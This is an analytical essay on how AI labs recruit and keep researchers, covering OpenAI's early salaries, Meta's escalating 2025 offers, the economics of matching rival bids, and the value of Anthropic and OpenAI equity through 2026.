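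Researchers were also attracted by the colleagues they would have. Brockman had chosen the ten researchers he wanted most, taken them to a winery in Napa Valley for a day and given them three weeks to decide. Nine accepted. Sutskever said afterwards that he chose OpenAI partly for the strength of the group and largely for its mission. At the winery, the candidates could see who they would be working with, and each acceptance made the job more attractive to the others. This also made the lab vulnerable. A rival that hired back two or three of the best-known people would have made the job less attractive to everyone else, which is probably why Musk asked about Sutskever first.

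The incumbents had loyal staff too. Brockman thought Alex Graves, one of the two best scientists OpenAI lacked, was out of reach because he was a "DeepMind loyalist". Money did not work well without an attractive lab. Apple was offering researchers $550,000 in cash, but Brockman did not think anyone good was accepting.

OpenAI also told recruits and the public that it would share most of its research, which appealed to people who disliked corporate secrecy. In January 2016 Musk forwarded the founders a warning that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system. Sutskever replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was "definitely the right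 strategy" for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term.

Sutskever was treating openness partly as a job benefit that he expected the lab to withdraw. It was a sensible benefit to choose, because Sauermann and Roach found that the most able young scientists would give up the most pay to publish, and a lab with no products loses little by letting them. But a recruit who accepted a lower salary mainly to publish would have had less reason to stay once the policy changed. OpenAI gave some warning of the change. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a magazine's fact-checker that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. By January 2018 he was telling Musk that the lab did not encourage people to write papers.

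Openness set OpenAI apart less than its name implies, because Google and Facebook also published a great deal. A researcher who only wanted to publish could have stayed at Google, which submitted 83 papers to one leading conference in 2018, far more than any university.

### What it paid them

In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a summary of the lab's pay and rivals' offers. New recruits would get a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, which they could take as stock. The bonus could fall to zero or grow with performance. The founding team had $275,000 and their Y Combinator stock, while Sutskever, Brockman and one other person had individual terms. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google.

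The table sets the rival figures beside the terms in Brockman's email and the pay that OpenAI later reported to the tax authorities.

| Researcher | Rival's pay or offer, per year | OpenAI's terms, February 2016 | OpenAI pay, 2016 | OpenAI pay, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | Individual terms | $1,900,000 | $748,908 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, verbal offer (Facebook) | $275,000 plus stock | No figure | $508,584 |
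| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it stock (Facebook) | $175,000 plus $125,000 bonus | No figure | No figure |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, including $600,000 in stock (Google) | $275,000 plus stock | $808,243, from March | No figure |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 plus stock | $275,000 | $718,728 |

The Y Combinator stock makes the founders' pay hard to compare with these bids. Brockman assumed that nobody could sell it for eight years and discounted its value by 20% for each of those years, so stock that eventually sells for $750,000 is worth about $126,000 today ($750,000 × 0.8⁸). He equated the $125,000 bonus with a 0.12% holding, so the founders' 0.25% would be worth about $260,000 if he measured both holdings in the same way. He warned that the stock was hard to value exactly.

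With the stock at that value, Zaremba's package came to about $535,000, 57% less than Facebook's verbal offer. Without the stock, it was 78% less. But if Facebook's offer was one of those at two or three times his market value, that market value was between $400,000 and $625,000, and he perhaps gave up little compared with a normal job. Schulman may have made no financial sacrifice once OpenAI had raised his salary.

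Sutskever clearly took less money to join OpenAI. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI," he told Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. His 2016 pay of $1.9 million, the highest at OpenAI, was less than a third of what he said Google had offered. It was still an unusually large sum for a new non-profit. The 2016 filing on the data site Siviq lists it as $900,000 of base pay and a $1 million bonus.

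OpenAI quickly gave up its flat salaries when it badly wanted someone, as it did with Goodfellow. He had told the lab that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman expected Google to fight to keep him and asked Musk whether OpenAI's offer should be final. Musk answered, "Let's go higher." The filing lists a $600,000 bonus for Goodfellow, the same amount he had been getting in Google stock each year, and $208,243 of base pay, which is about nine months at $275,000. OpenAI had roughly matched his old pay, though perhaps not whatever Google offered him to stay. He went back to Google after 11 months. If the $600,000 was a one-time signing bonus, he would have earned much less in his second year at OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that he left for this reason.

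Brockman was also worried about Tulloch, who was close to accepting but concerned about a pay cut of around $500,000 a year. He asked Musk whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to accept the cut. This approach would have screened out people who did not share the mission, but Musk preferred to pay whatever it took and said OpenAI could revisit existing salaries later if it had to. Schulman's pay in 2017 was 2.6 times its 2016 level, as one would expect once a growing lab has to pay newcomers more.

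### From salaries to shares

In summer 2017 the founders began discussing a for-profit company. OpenAI had about 55 staff and wanted 200 by January 2020. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI was short of smart people to try out ideas and needed far more chips. By late August the founders were negotiating who would own what. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, reported that Brockman and Sutskever worried that the proposed pool of shares for employees was too small. Brockman also argued for a larger stake on the grounds that Sutskever had in some ways contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google to pursue OpenAI's mission in 2015.

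In September the two men told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and had neglected the question of who would control a very powerful AI system. The talks collapsed that month, mainly because Musk demanded control, and OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being.

Pay remained a problem. "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018. He had a motive to blame pay, since he was answering Musk's complaint that OpenAI was failing, and a donor can fix pay. In the same email he called the moral high ground the lab's biggest tool and said it should try its best to remain a non-profit. He also wanted to grow to 900 people by the end of 2020, probably far more than would have accepted much lower pay for the sake of the mission.

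In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the non-profit. The first investors' cap was 100 times what they put in. OpenAI (2019) said the structure would let it "attract employees with startup-like equity"; Altman had used nearly the same phrase in his first email to Musk about the lab. Employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their own financial stake. Most staff moved to the new company.

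Hiring was only part of the reason OpenAI changed its non-profit structure, and probably the smaller part. Wages made up 59% of its spending in 2016, 51% in 2017 and 26% in 2018, according to filings ProPublica collected. Total spending rose from $11 million to $52 million over those years, while the wage bill fell slightly in 2018. In its history of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it sought a new structure because it needed billions of dollars for computing power. If chips had been cheaper, OpenAI might have stayed a non-profit for longer, but it still would have had nothing like Google's stock to offer researchers.

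Musk's lawyers argued at the trial in 2026 that the founders had used the change to enrich themselves. They showed the jury an entry from Brockman's journal for August 2017: "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" His stake is now worth nearly $30 billion. When asked about it in court, Brockman replied that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the verdict doesn't establish what motivated Brockman. Even if money was secondary for him, the journal suggests that it mattered a good deal to him by 2017.

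Decisions to join OpenAI in December 2015 are better evidence of belief in the mission than later ones. OpenAI had no shares then and no plan to issue any, so Sutskever could not have been counting on the stake of about $7 billion that he has today. He might have expected to earn more later, or to become more famous at a small lab than at Google, but he gave up millions of dollars a year with no obvious way of recovering the money. From 2019, someone who turned down Google for OpenAI could have been choosing the mission, the equity or both.

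## How do rivals use escalating offers, and how well did they work for Meta?

In 2015 OpenAI was trying to stop richer companies from luring away its first recruits with counteroffers. By 2025 it was one of the richer companies, and Meta was bidding for its staff. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did much of the recruiting himself, using escalating offers, which a recruiter raises in steps after a refusal or a rival bid. In June people who had spoken to him described offers starting at $2 million a year, and by August newspapers were reporting a bid of up to $1.5 billion for one man.

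### How recruiters raise their bids

Zuckerberg made a list of the people he wanted and visited some of them at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Goldman heard that he was also recruiting at his own houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. A candidate who hears from the chief executive can expect the new team to get money and chips, and a chief executive can raise an offer on the spot. The method only suits an employer that already knows whom it wants. MacLellan (2025), in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, quotes Anton Osika, head of the software start-up Lovable, as saying that he might pay above his usual range for the perfect engineer but didn't know who the best people were.

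A recruiter doesn't know the lowest offer a candidate would accept, and one way to find out is to start low and raise the bid. Suppose a researcher earns $2 million a year at a mission-driven lab and values its mission at another $15 million a year. A rival whose mission means nothing to the researcher has to pay more than $17 million a year. If it bids $5 million, then $12 million and then $18 million, the researcher will refuse twice and then accept. The value they placed on the mission didn't change, but someone who had heard only about the two refusals might have concluded that no amount of money would persuade them to leave.

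Escalation also gives candidates a reason to refuse. Someone who would be happy with $18 million will turn it down if they expect $25 million next week. A short deadline discourages waiting and leaves the current employer less time to prepare a counteroffer, but it can put off a careful candidate who wants to meet the team first. OpenAI gave the researchers it took to Napa Valley in 2015 three weeks to decide, even though this gave richer companies time to outbid it.

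Someone who leaves one year into an $8 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $6 million. Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and payment for equity left behind, but replacing shares at their current price is not enough for someone who expects them to triple in value.

Recruiters can also offer to pay people sooner. The investor Deedy Das said Zuckerberg was offering people at the big labs more than $10 million a year in "cold hard liquid money". Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose private shares were hard to sell, may have preferred that to shares worth more on paper.

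Finally, a rival can hire several colleagues at once. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Good colleagues are one of the main reasons to stay in a job, and hiring the whole group removes that reason. But this method is expensive and doesn't guarantee that the new hires will stay. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026.

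### How the current employer can reply

An employer can respond to a rival's offer by matching it or by making a retention grant, which is extra cash or equity that the employee keeps only if they stay for a set time.

To keep recruiters from hiring away its staff, OpenAI gave them more stock than its competitors did, sped up vesting for new employees and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. A bonus of that size is only 1.5% of a $100 million offer, so it can't have kept many people who had such an offer and were choosing on pay. It was probably more useful for keeping the much larger number of staff who might have left for an ordinary raise.

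Faster vesting or a shorter cliff attracts recruits but also makes it easier to leave. If the $8 million grant vested over two years instead of four, a person who left after one year would give up $4 million instead of $6 million. A rival that pays for equity left behind would pay $2 million less.

MacLellan reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD had said they would not match offers to keep talented employees. Su thought pay had to be in the same "zip code" as competitors' pay but could not imagine spending nine figures on one recruit. Altman's refusal is consistent with OpenAI's bonuses if the company pays them whether or not an employee has another offer.

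### Why refusing to match can pay

Refusing to match a rival's offer looks like a mistake at first. Take the researcher who earns $2 million and values the mission at $15 million. Suppose their work is worth $20 million a year to the current employer and $60 million to the rival, and neither will pay more than the work is worth to it.

If the employer matches, it will bid up to $20 million. The researcher values the mission at another $15 million, so the rival has to pay just over $35 million. If the employer refuses to match, the rival has to beat only the employer's $2 million plus the same $15 million, so just over $17 million is enough. The researcher leaves in both cases, but matching costs the rival an extra $18 million and costs the employer nothing.

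Matching looks even better against a weaker rival. If the rival would pay at most $25 million, the current employer can keep the researcher for a little over $10 million, because the researcher values its mission at $15 million. The researcher's work is worth $20 million, so the employer gains almost $10 million by matching, whereas it gets nothing if it refuses and the researcher leaves.

*To Match or Not to Match?* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2004) models a labour market in which employees can look for other jobs. When an employee already has an outside offer, the employer does best to match it. Their working paper adds the condition that the new wage must not exceed what the worker produces. But employees who know that outside offers lead to raises will search harder for them, which costs the firm money. Some firms therefore do better if they can commit never to match.

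In the example, this incentive is strong when the employer matches offers, because a bid from the $60 million rival lifts the value of the researcher's best option from $17 million to just over $35 million. If the employer refuses to match, the rival can hire the researcher for just over $17 million. The researcher then gains almost nothing by moving and has little reason to spend weeks on interviews.

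Suppose a lab has 100 such researchers, and 30 of them would find a rival willing to pay up to $25 million if the lab matches outside offers, but only 10 would if it refuses. Matching keeps all 30 by raising their pay from $2 million to about $10 million each, which costs $240 million a year. If the lab refuses, all 10 leave. Each was producing $20 million for $2 million in pay, so the lab loses $180 million. Refusing is $60 million cheaper, but if 14 people left, the loss would be $252 million and matching would be the better policy.

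Whether the policy works therefore depends on how much a refusal reduces the number of outside bids. It probably reduces ordinary job-hunting a good deal, but it can do much less about a chief executive who phones people who were not looking for a job, as Zuckerberg did. A second rich bidder also weakens the policy. If another company would pay the researcher up to $50 million, the first rival has to pay just over $50 million whatever the current employer does.

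Another reason to refuse is that matching rewards whoever the rival happened to call. An equally good colleague who got no call stays at $2 million and may reasonably resent it. If the lab had to raise all 100 researchers to $10 million to avoid this, it would cost an extra $800 million a year. Apple may have had this problem in mind when Meta bid for Ruoming Pang, who oversaw its AI models. Meta offered him more than Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive, and Apple declined to counter.

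A lab also can't see how much its employees value the mission. For example, a researcher with a rival offer of $16 million might be willing to stay for $2 million, because staying is worth $17 million to them, but they have an incentive not to admit it. If the lab matched the offer, it would pay an extra $14 million to keep someone who would have stayed anyway.

In the market that Postel-Vinay and Robin consider plausible, productive firms match outside offers, and the firms that refuse are unproductive ones with bad jobs. Anthropic also refuses to match, but it is hardly an unproductive firm with bad jobs. Its mission may explain why it can refuse. Without the mission, a lab that refused to match would lose the researcher to any offer above $2 million. A mission worth $15 million to the researcher raises that threshold to $17 million, but a rival willing to pay $60 million could still hire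 them.

The policy of not matching offers also has to be believable, because staff know that matching becomes tempting again when a star is about to leave. A chief executive who has publicly ruled out matching will be more embarrassed to make an exception, which may be why several announced the policy.

### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta was bidding from a weak position. Most of the researchers who built its first Llama language model had left, and its older research group had lost much of its influence. Zuckerberg wanted a new team of about 50 people to catch up with Google and OpenAI. He planned to invest up to $15 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to Meta with key members of his staff to lead the new effort, which Meta called Superintelligence Labs.

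The reported sums vary enormously, partly because they refer to different people and different lengths of time.

| Reported offer | Average per year | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $2 million a year | $2 million | Das heard it from candidates; most of it would have been equity |
| More than $10 million a year in liquid pay, for staff at big labs | More than $10 million | Das is again the source |
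| $100 million | $25 million if spread over four years | Accounts differ on whether this was a signing bonus, a year's pay or a four-year total |
| Up to $300 million over four years | $75 million | Only the largest packages reached this level |
| Up to $1.5 billion over six years, for Andrew Tulloch | $250 million | Meta disputes the figure |

Meta denied the largest reported offer, $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the offer, wrote that Tulloch would have received that much only if every bonus had paid out and the shares had done well. Meta did not deny that it was trying to hire elite researchers from its rivals, and MacLellan wrote that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million.

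Many people accepted Meta's offers. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, joined Meta. So did Pang, for a package that Bloomberg put at hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Meta also recruited Johan Schalkwyk from the voice start-up Sesame AI, and Jack Rae, a principal researcher at Google DeepMind, was expected to join. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, the company he had founded with Ilya Sutskever.

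Das knew of several researchers who had turned Zuckerberg down and gone to OpenAI or Anthropic. Jacobs reported in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* that by August 2025 Meta had hired only a limited number of people from competing AI start-ups, and that most of its approaches to well-known researchers had failed. No one has published a full list of Meta's offers, so the acceptance rate cannot be calculated. Press reports are a poor substitute because a refusal of $2 million seldom makes the news, while a refusal of $100 million is good publicity for the researcher and their employer.

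Later that month Meta announced a hiring freeze in its AI division. By then the bidding had spread beyond Meta. Microsoft took more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and Elon Musk's company xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told candidates that xAI's shares had more room to grow.

### Why people refused Meta

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the best-known explanation in a podcast interview in July 2025. He thought Meta's campaign had affected Anthropic less than many other companies because Anthropic's staff were so committed to the mission. In the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said they reasoned that "my best-case scenario at Meta is that we make money", whereas at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity. Some outlets credited his words to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, but the episode page,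 Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, lists Mann as the guest.

Mann was describing other people's motives, and as a co-founder he had an obvious interest in describing them this way. He also said that people in other circumstances might find the choice much harder, and that he didn't blame anyone who accepted.

He also argued that $100 million over four years was cheap compared with what one person's efficiency gains can save. That supports high pay, but it is awkward for a lab that relies on its mission to keep researchers. If a researcher is worth $25 million a year but stays for $2 million because they believe in the work, the lab keeps most of the value they produce, and part of their sacrifice benefits its shareholders, who include their colleagues.

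Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, had talked to some of the researchers who received these bids. He told MacLellan that many of them were gambling that their equity in a younger, smaller company would become worth more than the offer. Others said they cared more about the mission than the money, and Agrawal thought they were sincere.

Some researchers turned Meta down for reasons that had more to do with Meta than with their own employer. Meta had laid off about 3,600 people early in 2025, and one researcher told Goldman that people no longer trusted it after the "weedwacker" cuts. Someone who refused for this reason might have accepted the same money from Google.

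Amodei's refusal to match rival offers makes the decisions of Anthropic's staff a little easier to interpret. At a company that matches, people may turn down a rival because they have just had a large raise. Anthropic's staff could not expect one, so those who stayed must have had another reason, which could still have been their shares.

### Thinking Machines a year later

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, became the main example of researchers turning down Meta's offers. Meta tried to acquire the whole company, and Murati refused. Zuckerberg then approached her staff one by one, and everyone he approached said no. Jacobs put their number at dozens, while Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* put it at more than a dozen. Jacobs attributed the refusals to loyalty to the mission, a wish to shape the company from within and doubts about using breakthrough technology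 mainly to sell advertising.

Tulloch, a co-founder, was the first to change his mind, telling colleagues in October 2025 that he was leaving for Meta. A spokeswoman for the start-up said he had gone "for personal reasons" (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta*). Nobody has disclosed what Meta paid him, so whether a higher bid persuaded him is unknown. If he had originally stayed only for his equity, October was an odd time to leave, because by the end of the year the start-up was discussing a funding round at $50 billion, about four times its July valuation. He may have doubted that the round would happen, or his reasons may have been personal, as the company said.

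The next departures came in January 2026, when OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo as saying the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". Zoph was to report to Simo, and the other two to Zoph, so OpenAI hired a small team along with its leader.

The two companies disagreed about how Zoph came to leave. Murati reportedly told staff that her company had dismissed Zoph over conduct, which would mean that Zoph did not simply choose a better offer. Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati two days before the dismissal that he might leave, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

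A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the wider group's departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and called OpenAI's packages "insane". The researcher said some staff had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan, which Thinking Machines had since addressed. The researcher suspected that OpenAI wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, OpenAI had a reason to pay these recruits more than their research was worth to it. This account comes from one unnamed source outside Thinking Machines.

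In spring 2026 Meta hired five more members of the start-up's founding team. Lilian Weng left in the summer for health reasons and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph left OpenAI again in June after running its enterprise sales. He later moved to Google. In August Metz joined Meta, where he reports to Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

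| Co-founder | Summer 2025 | First move | Second move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrew Tulloch | Refused Meta | Meta, October 2025 | Left in September 2026, reportedly for Anthropic |
| Barret Zoph | At Thinking Machines | OpenAI, January 2026 | Left in June 2026, then joined Google |
| Luke Metz | At Thinking Machines | OpenAI, January 2026 | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | At Thinking Machines | Left in summer 2026, reportedly for OpenAI | None reported |

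Meta eventually hired seven people, including Tulloch and Metz, from a start-up whose staff had all turned it down. The refusals in 2025 were weak evidence of a lasting attachment, but may still have been sincere. A researcher can stay because of colleagues, just as some of OpenAI's first recruits joined because of them, and each departure weakens that reason. Meta could wait until the company had changed and ask again, rather than having to persuade everyone at once.

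Tulloch's career shows why it is risky to read too much into any single decision. He was the Facebook researcher who worried in 2016 that joining OpenAI would cost him about $500,000 a year. He evidently stayed, since he spent 11 years at Facebook, later renamed Meta, and left for OpenAI only in 2023. He then helped found Thinking Machines, turned Meta down, later joined it and left again. A reporter might have called him mercenary in 2016, but one who met him in August 2025 described him as the opposite.

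### What Meta got for its money

Meta's offers were clearly effective at recruiting people. Within months it had hired researchers from OpenAI, Apple and several start-ups, and a year later it was still attracting people like Metz. Keeping recruits was harder, and Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 several prized ones had quickly left, some for OpenAI.

Tulloch left in September, after eleven months. A person briefed on the matter, cited in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), said he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. Muse launched the day before the news of his departure broke. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story, and no outlet had learned his reasons.

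If the Journal is right, the man who reportedly received the largest offer in the industry left for Anthropic, which had refused to match rivals' offers to its current staff. His move is weak evidence that mission outweighed money, because Anthropic could still pay new recruits well. TNW had reported in August that it paid the highest salaries in the industry, and its stock market listing was two months away.

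The recruits' achievements are harder to judge. Meta released several new models in 2026, and Muse gave it a consumer product that could send emails and shop online for its users, but Calcalist still described the company as racing to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta might have been further behind without the campaign, since it had already lost so many of its own researchers. The campaign also took researchers away from its competitors, at least for a while, which would have been worth something to Meta even if Muse had failed.

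How much Meta wasted on people who left early depends on when it paid them. A recruit with a $300 million package who left after eleven months would have received about $69 million if the money accrued evenly over four years. If half were a signing bonus and the rest accrued evenly, the total would be about $184 million, unless the contract let Meta reclaim the bonus. Cash up front is a good way to recruit someone from a lab whose shares they can't yet sell. Once they have the cash, though, they have less reason to stay, and the next recruiter has less unvested equity to replace.

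## When does equity make the mission-driven lab the better-paid choice?

According to the economist Ajay Agrawal, many of the researchers who refused Meta in 2025 were betting on their own employer's shares. Anthropic shares worth $1 million in September 2025 were worth several million when the company listed on 19 November 2026. Staying at Anthropic may therefore have been the better-paid choice even for people who did not care about the mission.

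### Anthropic's valuation from 2024 to the listing

Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September 2025. In February 2026 it was preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion or more, and in May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price of $83 a share.

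The table takes $1 million of shares at each of these valuations and scales it up to $1.5 trillion.

| Date of grant | Valuation | Worth at the listing price, before dilution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | $18 billion | About $80 million |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $8.2 million |
| February 2026 | $350 billion | $4.3 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.55 million |
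| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1 million |

All but the last of these figures are too high, because a valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and a company creates new shares whenever it raises money. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* notes that in the May round, Bloomberg valued Anthropic at $965 billion and the New York Times at $900 billion. The $65 billion difference is the money that investors had just put in, which raised the company's valuation without making existing shares more valuable.

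Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the seven co-founders' roughly 1.69 billion shares at $99.3 billion at the last private price, which is about $58.80 a share. The listing price was 41% higher, so $1 million of shares from the May round became $1.41 million rather than $1.55 million. The correction is larger for older grants because Anthropic issued more shares between those grants and the listing. If the number of shares grew by a quarter between September 2025 and the listing, the $8.2 million in the table falls to about $6.6 million, still a very large return for 14 months.

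Anyone with options also has to subtract the exercise price. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91. The average option was therefore worth about $80 at the listing price. But the average exercise price includes options granted when the company was tiny, and someone who joined in 2026 probably has a much higher one. Tax takes more than the exercise price does, nearly half for a high earner in California, but it also applies to an incumbent's stock units, so it rarely changes which offer is better.

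Even the listing-day valuation depends on which shares it includes. MarketWatch found 13.4 billion outstanding shares in the prospectus, which makes Anthropic worth $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. The $1.5 trillion figure also includes shares that people could still claim through options and other awards. A recruit offered "a millionth of the company" could be getting $1.1 million or $1.5 million, and would need to ask for the number of shares and the price of each to know which.

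### Was refusing Meta the better-paid choice?

When Meta was making its $100 million offers in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's most recent funding round had valued it at $61.5 billion. A researcher due $4.1 million of shares at that price would have had about $100 million at the listing price, before dilution. If the number of shares grew by a third in the meantime, the researcher would have needed about $5.5 million of shares to reach the same amount.

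Nobody has published how much equity the people Meta approached held. But hundreds of Anthropic's employees ended up with as much as Meta's most famous offer. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more, and Cameron cites an estimate of 600. Both figures refer to paper wealth, and some of those people joined so early that they would have been rich by 2025 anyway.

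Researchers choosing in 2025 could not know any of this, so their motives depended on what they expected. Suppose one of them had $5 million of shares and saw a one in four chance that the price would rise to 8.2 times its current level and a three in four chance that it would halve. The expected price is 0.25 × 8.2 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 2.4 times the current price, so the shares have an expected value of about $12.1 million.

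How much cash the researcher would have accepted for those shares depends on how they planned to use the money. Someone who has no other savings and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of money, as in the earlier model of wealth, would swap the shares for about $5 million, because the small chance of a huge gain and the large chance of a loss almost exactly cancel out. Someone who planned to give everything away, and cared only about the average amount donated, would want at least $12.1 million. This gives generous staff a financial reason, which their more self-interested colleagues lack, to stay at a risky lab.

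Belief in the mission and optimism about the shares also tend to go together. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has reason both to worry about AI safety and to think a leading lab's shares are undervalued. They might turn down an offer from Meta for either reason, and might not be sure which one decided it.

The same argument is weaker for people who join Anthropic now. Another 8.2-fold rise would make it worth about $12.3 trillion. Meta is worth about $1.6 trillion, so a recruit choosing between the two in late 2026 is comparing shares in two listed companies of roughly the same size. Anthropic may still grow faster, but professional investors have already bid up its share price to reflect that possibility.

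Most of Anthropic's current staff also missed the largest gains. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so more than 80% of them must have joined after 2024. This makes Fore's headline average of over $40 million per employee misleading. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, roughly half the workforce, hold more than $10 million. The median employee therefore has about $10 million, around a quarter of the average.

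### What Anthropic's personnel costs measure

Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes reported that stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million over that period, so most of the extra pay was in stock.

Personnel costs in the third quarter came to just over $1.7 billion, of which $1.1 billion was stock, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the filing. The remaining $600 million or so covered wages, bonuses, benefits and employer payroll tax. For 5,300 employees, that is an annual rate of about $830,000 in stock and $450,000 in other costs per person.

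These figures are accounting costs, not take-home pay. Under American accounting rules, a company generally values a stock award on the day it makes the grant and spreads that cost over the vesting period. If someone received $1 million of Anthropic shares in September 2025, vesting over four years, Anthropic would record a cost of $250,000 a year. At the listing price, the shares that vest each year are worth about $2 million before dilution. The recorded cost doesn't change with the share price, so it would also stay at $250,000 a year if the shares halved in value.

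The rest of the cost is also a poor measure of what researchers receive, because it includes payroll tax and health insurance, which aren't paid to employees, and the average covers sales staff and lawyers as well. Dividing by the number of staff at the end of the quarter also makes the average a little too low, because the company had fewer staff when the quarter began.

Comparing Anthropic's $1.28 million per head with an offer from Meta is therefore a mistake. The stock in Meta's offer is valued at today's share price, while Anthropic's costs are based on its own share prices over the past few years. For a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, the $1.28 million figure could be several times too low.

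Anthropic depends less on equity to pay people than it used to. Its personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023, but 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It could now afford to offer much more cash, as Google and Meta do, if recruits came to doubt the value of its shares.

### Equity at OpenAI, the incumbents and start-ups

OpenAI's old profit participation units capped holders' returns. The cap cost them nothing in ordinary times, but it would have cost them a great deal if the company succeeded spectacularly, and the chance of such success is what makes private equity attractive. OpenAI's switch to ordinary stock in 2025 made its offers easier to compare with Anthropic's.

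OpenAI also made its stock easier to earn and to sell. It cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in 2025 and abolished it at the end of that year, so a recruit who leaves after a few months now keeps some stock. In October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. Staff still depend on such sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing but was considering a 2027 date.

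OpenAI's shares have been a good investment, but Anthropic's have been a better one. OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March 2026, or $730 billion by the New York Times's figure, which presumably excludes newly invested money. The lower figure better reflects the change in share price. By that figure, $1 million of OpenAI stock at the October price was worth $1.46 million five months later. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold in the eight months to May. A researcher who joined OpenAI instead of Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, for stock of the same paper value, therefore gave up a lot of money, probably without expecting to.

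An employee of Google or Meta who doubts the company's prospects can sell shares as they vest and put the money into an index fund. Staff at a private lab can't do this, and their salary, savings and next job may all depend on one company. A dollar of Google stock is therefore worth about a dollar to anyone, while a dollar of private stock may be worth three dollars to an optimist and fifty cents to a colleague who needs cash for a mortgage.

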